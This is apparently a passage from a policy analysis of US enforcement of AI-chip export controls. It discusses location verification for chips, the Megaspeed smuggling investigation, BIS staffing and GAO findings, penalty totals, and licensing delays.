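Location verification could let BIS detect, without sending an inspector, that chips had moved. In one design, a server at a known place sends a chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 750 kilometers from the server.

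Suppose a reseller says its servers are in southern Malaysia. A verification server in nearby Singapore should get a reply within a few milliseconds, while a reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 25. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the key or otherwise defeating the chip's security. Regular checks would also defeat the tactic of the Malaysian broker who kept chips in a data center for a few weeks in case inspectors came.

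A smuggler could disconnect the chips from the internet. The missing replies would give BIS a lead, but a power cut or a cautious customer could also stop the replies. Location verification also does not address a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips are at their declared location.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip. Chipmakers would bear much of the cost, but BIS would have to investigate the resulting alerts. Neither 2027 funding bill sets aside money for that work in its paragraph on BIS.

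Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, but it has argued strongly against building "kill switches" or backdoors into chips, saying hackers could exploit them. A system that only measures how long a chip takes to reply does not need the ability to shut it down, but foreign buyers may still distrust it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American proposals to track chips.

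### Help from intelligence agencies

Some proposals would put intelligence analysts on the same teams as BIS agents. The agents mostly work from shipping records, company files and tips, while intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or satellite images of data centers that could show where smuggled chips are going. An analyst who saw signs of a shipment could then alert an agent before it left port.

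The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a similar effort, in which the Commerce Department would work with intelligence officials to monitor chip diversion around the world. BIS could then send more inspectors to high-risk countries where it has no export control officer. The president can order this cooperation without a new law, and lending BIS ten or twenty analysts would cost far less than doubling the enforcement unit. But the agencies that lent them would have fewer people for their own work. Prosecutors often cannot use secret intelligence in open court, so BIS agents would still have to find unclassified evidence for each case.

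## Is lack of money the main reason enforcement falls short?

Lack of money probably explains part of the problem, but some failures had other causes. Former officials allege that political appointees stalled chip investigations in 2025. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that BIS had no long-term plan for its staff. Some of the trade that worries Congress was legal when it happened. And BIS imposed far larger penalties in 2025 than in 2024, even though its budget had not yet grown.

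### Did political appointees hold back investigations?

Insiders quoted in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. Dozens of inquiries "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, according to the report as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), and frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI. International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) notes that CBS relied on four anonymous sources. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations "completely false."

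If the sources are right, more money would not have kept these cases from stalling, because BIS already had the leads and people working on them. But investigations also stall for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence, and agents who believed in a case might blame their superiors even then.

The public knows most about the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that BIS suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company had more than $13 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to a Reuters report cited by International Business Times. The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account in a joint statement published on November 17 (Department of Justice, 2026). Most other details come from unnamed officials.

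| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singapore officers inspect the site and interview the chief executive | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's top lawyer contacts the investigators, citing permission from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler | Unnamed officials |
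| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore government |
| Late 2025 | BIS stops work on the case at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed officials |
| November 2026 | The two departments confirm that Justice leads a criminal investigation | Joint statement |

The dispute is mainly about what happened in August 2025. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the investigators to ask about their inquiry and wrote that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The email alarmed the investigators because Kessler was their superior, and some thought his contact with Nvidia could taint the case. They declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the email. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book,"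 according to the timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

A Bloomberg report is more damaging to Kessler. According to a summary in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), after a call from Teter, BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler and faced limits on what they could investigate. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Commerce officials deny that senior figures interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. Megaspeed denies breaking any law.

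Even by the critics' account, the transfer to the Justice Department may have protected the case. The New York Times' sources said officials moved the case quickly so that Kessler's contact with Nvidia would not compromise the government's work. The joint statement does not date the transfer, mention Teter's email or announce any charges.

The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. The company was still not on Commerce's trade blacklist on November 10, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). Two weeks later, the United States had blacklisted it and six related firms (Wong, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). The blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection in Singapore, and only after the case had become a scandal.

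Money is an unlikely reason for the wait, since BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023. Agents had already interviewed the chief executive, so the delay probably wasn't meant to avoid alerting a suspect, which is sometimes why governments delay a listing. Other agencies also have a say in listings, so Commerce may not have been solely responsible, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13 that "Commerce has the pen." Three days later, President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," which is too vague to establish what Lutnick delayed or why.

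Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department is not investigating Lutnick, who is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026).

People who blame a lack of resources can reply that smuggling was already widespread in 2024, before Lutnick and Kessler took office. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China that year, which interference in 2025 can't explain. Their colleague Caleb Withers of CNAS blames "chronic underresourcing" at BIS, CyberScoop reported.

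They can also point out that chip cases have continued to reach court. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, which is evidence against a general refusal to enforce the rules. But some of those cases may have gone ahead because agents took them to the FBI, so they don't disprove the CBS account.

The backlog of cases and leads that Kessler described could come from having too few agents or from managers not letting agents finish cases. If managers are the cause, doubling the number of agents could mostly produce more unfinished cases.

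### Could BIS put a doubled budget to use?

BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in the bureau's budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials couldn't say what had happened to the plan because the employees who worked on it had left. The officials told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

GAO also asked how BIS decided how many positions to request from Congress. BIS described a staffing model but did not provide it, and its documents did not clearly show how it had reached its numbers. The bureau counts license applications and end-use checks but doesn't measure how long each takes, so it cannot readily estimate how many more employees a rise in work would require. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

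These findings make it hard to tell whether the enforcement unit needs 370 more people, as the 2027 request proposes, or 150, or 600, but they do not show that BIS has enough people.

Hiring 370 people would be difficult in any case. The enforcement unit grew from 247 positions in 2024 to 299 in 2026, or about 26 a year. BIS would have to expand the unit about 14 times as fast to fill all the new positions in one year.

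BIS would also have to replace the people who leave. Staff turnover across BIS reached nearly 20 percent, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The enforcement unit's own rate may be lower, but at the BIS-wide rate it would lose about 60 of its current staff within a year, and BIS would need about 430 recruits to reach its target. That is more people than the unit employs now, and the remaining experienced agents would have to train them while running their own cases.

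Some of the departures resulted from the administration's decisions. Marine Link reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the bureau had lost staff through buyouts and resignations and had pushed out experts. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. A larger budget would pay for replacements, but it would give people who left for those reasons little incentive to return.

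BIS has absorbed new staff before, though on a much smaller scale. At the end of fiscal 2024, before the buyouts, only 52 of its 585 positions were vacant, or 9 percent. BIS had also used emergency money for Ukraine to create 57 temporary positions, and it moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. Congress could address the hiring problem by spreading the expansion over several years, which the House bill would make easier because more of its money has no deadline.

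GAO found other weaknesses that have little to do with the number of staff. The Defense, Energy and State departments also review license applications, but BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few of their reviewers can open. Energy officials said they did not always know when a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a formal dispute, which would force BIS to share more information but waste time at every agency involved.

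BIS also removed conditions from licenses without consulting the agencies that had requested those conditions. Defense officials identified seven such licenses. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them, saying the conditions were redundant or irrelevant to the sale. Agreeing on who may remove a condition would cost almost nothing, unlike linking the computer systems.

### Sales that the rules allowed

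Hiring more agents would not stop sales that the rules allow, and agents struggle to punish sales that are arguably legal. For example, it was disputed whether the November 2023 license requirement covered AI chips sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and BIS did not confirm that it did until May 2026.

The uncertainty mattered because prosecutors must prove that a defendant broke export law willfully. An exporter who had honestly misread the rule would have had a defense, no matter how many agents worked on the case. BIS can usually impose an administrative penalty without proving intent, but a company with a plausible reading of the rule is more likely to contest it. A few pages of guidance could have removed much of the doubt, but BIS took two and a half years to issue it.

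The Megaspeed case shows another gap. International Business Times notes that selling chips to Megaspeed would not have been illegal at the time. That is true only if the company had no Chinese parent and the seller did not know the chips would go to China, but a sale could meet both conditions and still supply a smuggler. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress in early December that some chips might be reaching China illegally and that the supply chain was "very complicated." Nvidia sells to computer makers, which sell to data centers and cloud companies.

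Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad without a license until BIS changed its rules in November 2026. More inspections would not have addressed this before then, because an inspector who found every chip in its declared place and a Chinese company using all of them would generally have had no violation to report.

But closing gaps in the rules gives BIS more to check. So analysts who blame a lack of resources can agree that the rules were too weak and still argue that stricter rules will achieve little without more staff.

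BIS also depends on other governments. Its agents have no police powers in Singapore, and they inspected Megaspeed together with Singapore's own officers. The Ministry of Home Affairs there said on November 12 that the United States had provided little help with Singapore's investigation, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore says it asked for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance" (Public Trust Tracker). The usual worry in export enforcement is the reverse, that the host country won't cooperate.

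Singapore's police found no offense, though their investigation continues, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). More American evidence might have changed that result or confirmed that Megaspeed broke no Singapore law. US officials may have had a good reason to share little, since investigators often restrict what they disclose during a criminal inquiry.

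The extra overseas officials requested for 2027 should make it easier to keep in touch with foreign police, but they could not pass on evidence that Washington had decided to withhold. The United States and Singapore have agreed to keep talking, and Singapore's prime minister said on November 24 that his country was working with the United States on chip export enforcement.

### What do the record penalties show?

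Kessler counts $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, though BIS's budget did not increase. At first sight, this suggests that BIS had spare capacity and only needed leaders who would use it.

Most of the evidence on the penalties points to a few large settlements instead. Cadence's $95 million fine was 29 percent of the 2025 total and almost six times what BIS imposed in all of 2024. Investigations of large companies usually take years, so BIS probably did much of the work on that case before 2025.

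The comparison also starts from a very low year. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, nearly as much as the total penalties for 2025. In a joint statement, the Commerce and Justice departments claim an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration," but given the Seagate penalty, that can only be true of a year with low penalties, such as 2024. The number of cases BIS opened and finished would be a better measure of its capacity than the dollar amount of the penalties it imposed.

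Little of the known money from enforcement came from AI chip cases. The payments by Cadence and Applied Materials did not involve smuggled chips, and the joint statement's claim covers all export control cases.

Corporate settlements also depend less on BIS's own staff. A large company under investigation typically hires lawyers to search its records and then negotiates, because it wants to stay in business. Smugglers hide the evidence, so investigators have to find it themselves. Fortune (2026) describes a recent case in which a defendant allegedly told an associate to delete references to China because they would "draw attention from US government." Smuggling cases are also more likely to result in a criminal charge than a large fine. BIS could therefore impose record penalties while still having too few agents to pursue smugglers.

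### Would licensing officers be a better use of the money?

Some in industry think BIS has asked for the wrong kind of staff. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* says the missing staff are those who process licenses and explain the rules to exporters.

The workload figures partly support this view. BIS processed about 114 license applications for each position in its licensing unit in 2013 and 174 in 2023, while end-use checks per enforcement position hardly changed. But over the same period, the licensing unit's requests to classify goods fell by a third, and its reviews of which agency controls a product fell by 84 percent. Across applications, classification requests, these reviews and license determinations, the unit handled about 34 percent more items with the same number of positions. That is still a large increase, and it doesn't reflect differences in how long each item takes.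 An application for thousands of AI chips can take far longer than a routine one.

Licensing has slowed since then. BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses amid the staff losses, and reviews took several months, according to Transport Topics. Billions of dollars' worth of exports were waiting for approval, and industry groups, which have a commercial interest in faster approvals, warned that the delays were hurting American competitiveness. The delays also matter for enforcement. BIS learns about a buyer from the license application before the chips leave the country, and officers with a long queue have less time to check whether the buyer is genuine. The November 2026 rule will make that queue longer.

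Clear guidance could also prevent violations more cheaply than agents can investigate them. A dealer who knows the warning signs can turn away a suspicious reseller in an afternoon, while an agent may spend years investigating the same sale after it goes through. But according to Marine Link's sources, BIS under Lutnick restricted its communication with industry and failed to issue rules that companies were expecting.

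None of this would catch a smuggler who never applies for a license, and a lack of officers was not the only cause of the delays. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also attributes them to a lack of policy direction. In July 2025 Lutnick and other officials confirmed that Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China, but BIS did not promptly issue the licenses. In 2026 it approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China within six months. The pace of the largest deals seems to depend more on decisions by senior officials than on the number of officers. Smaller exporters, whose applications rarely reach the secretary, would probably gain more from extra licensing staff.
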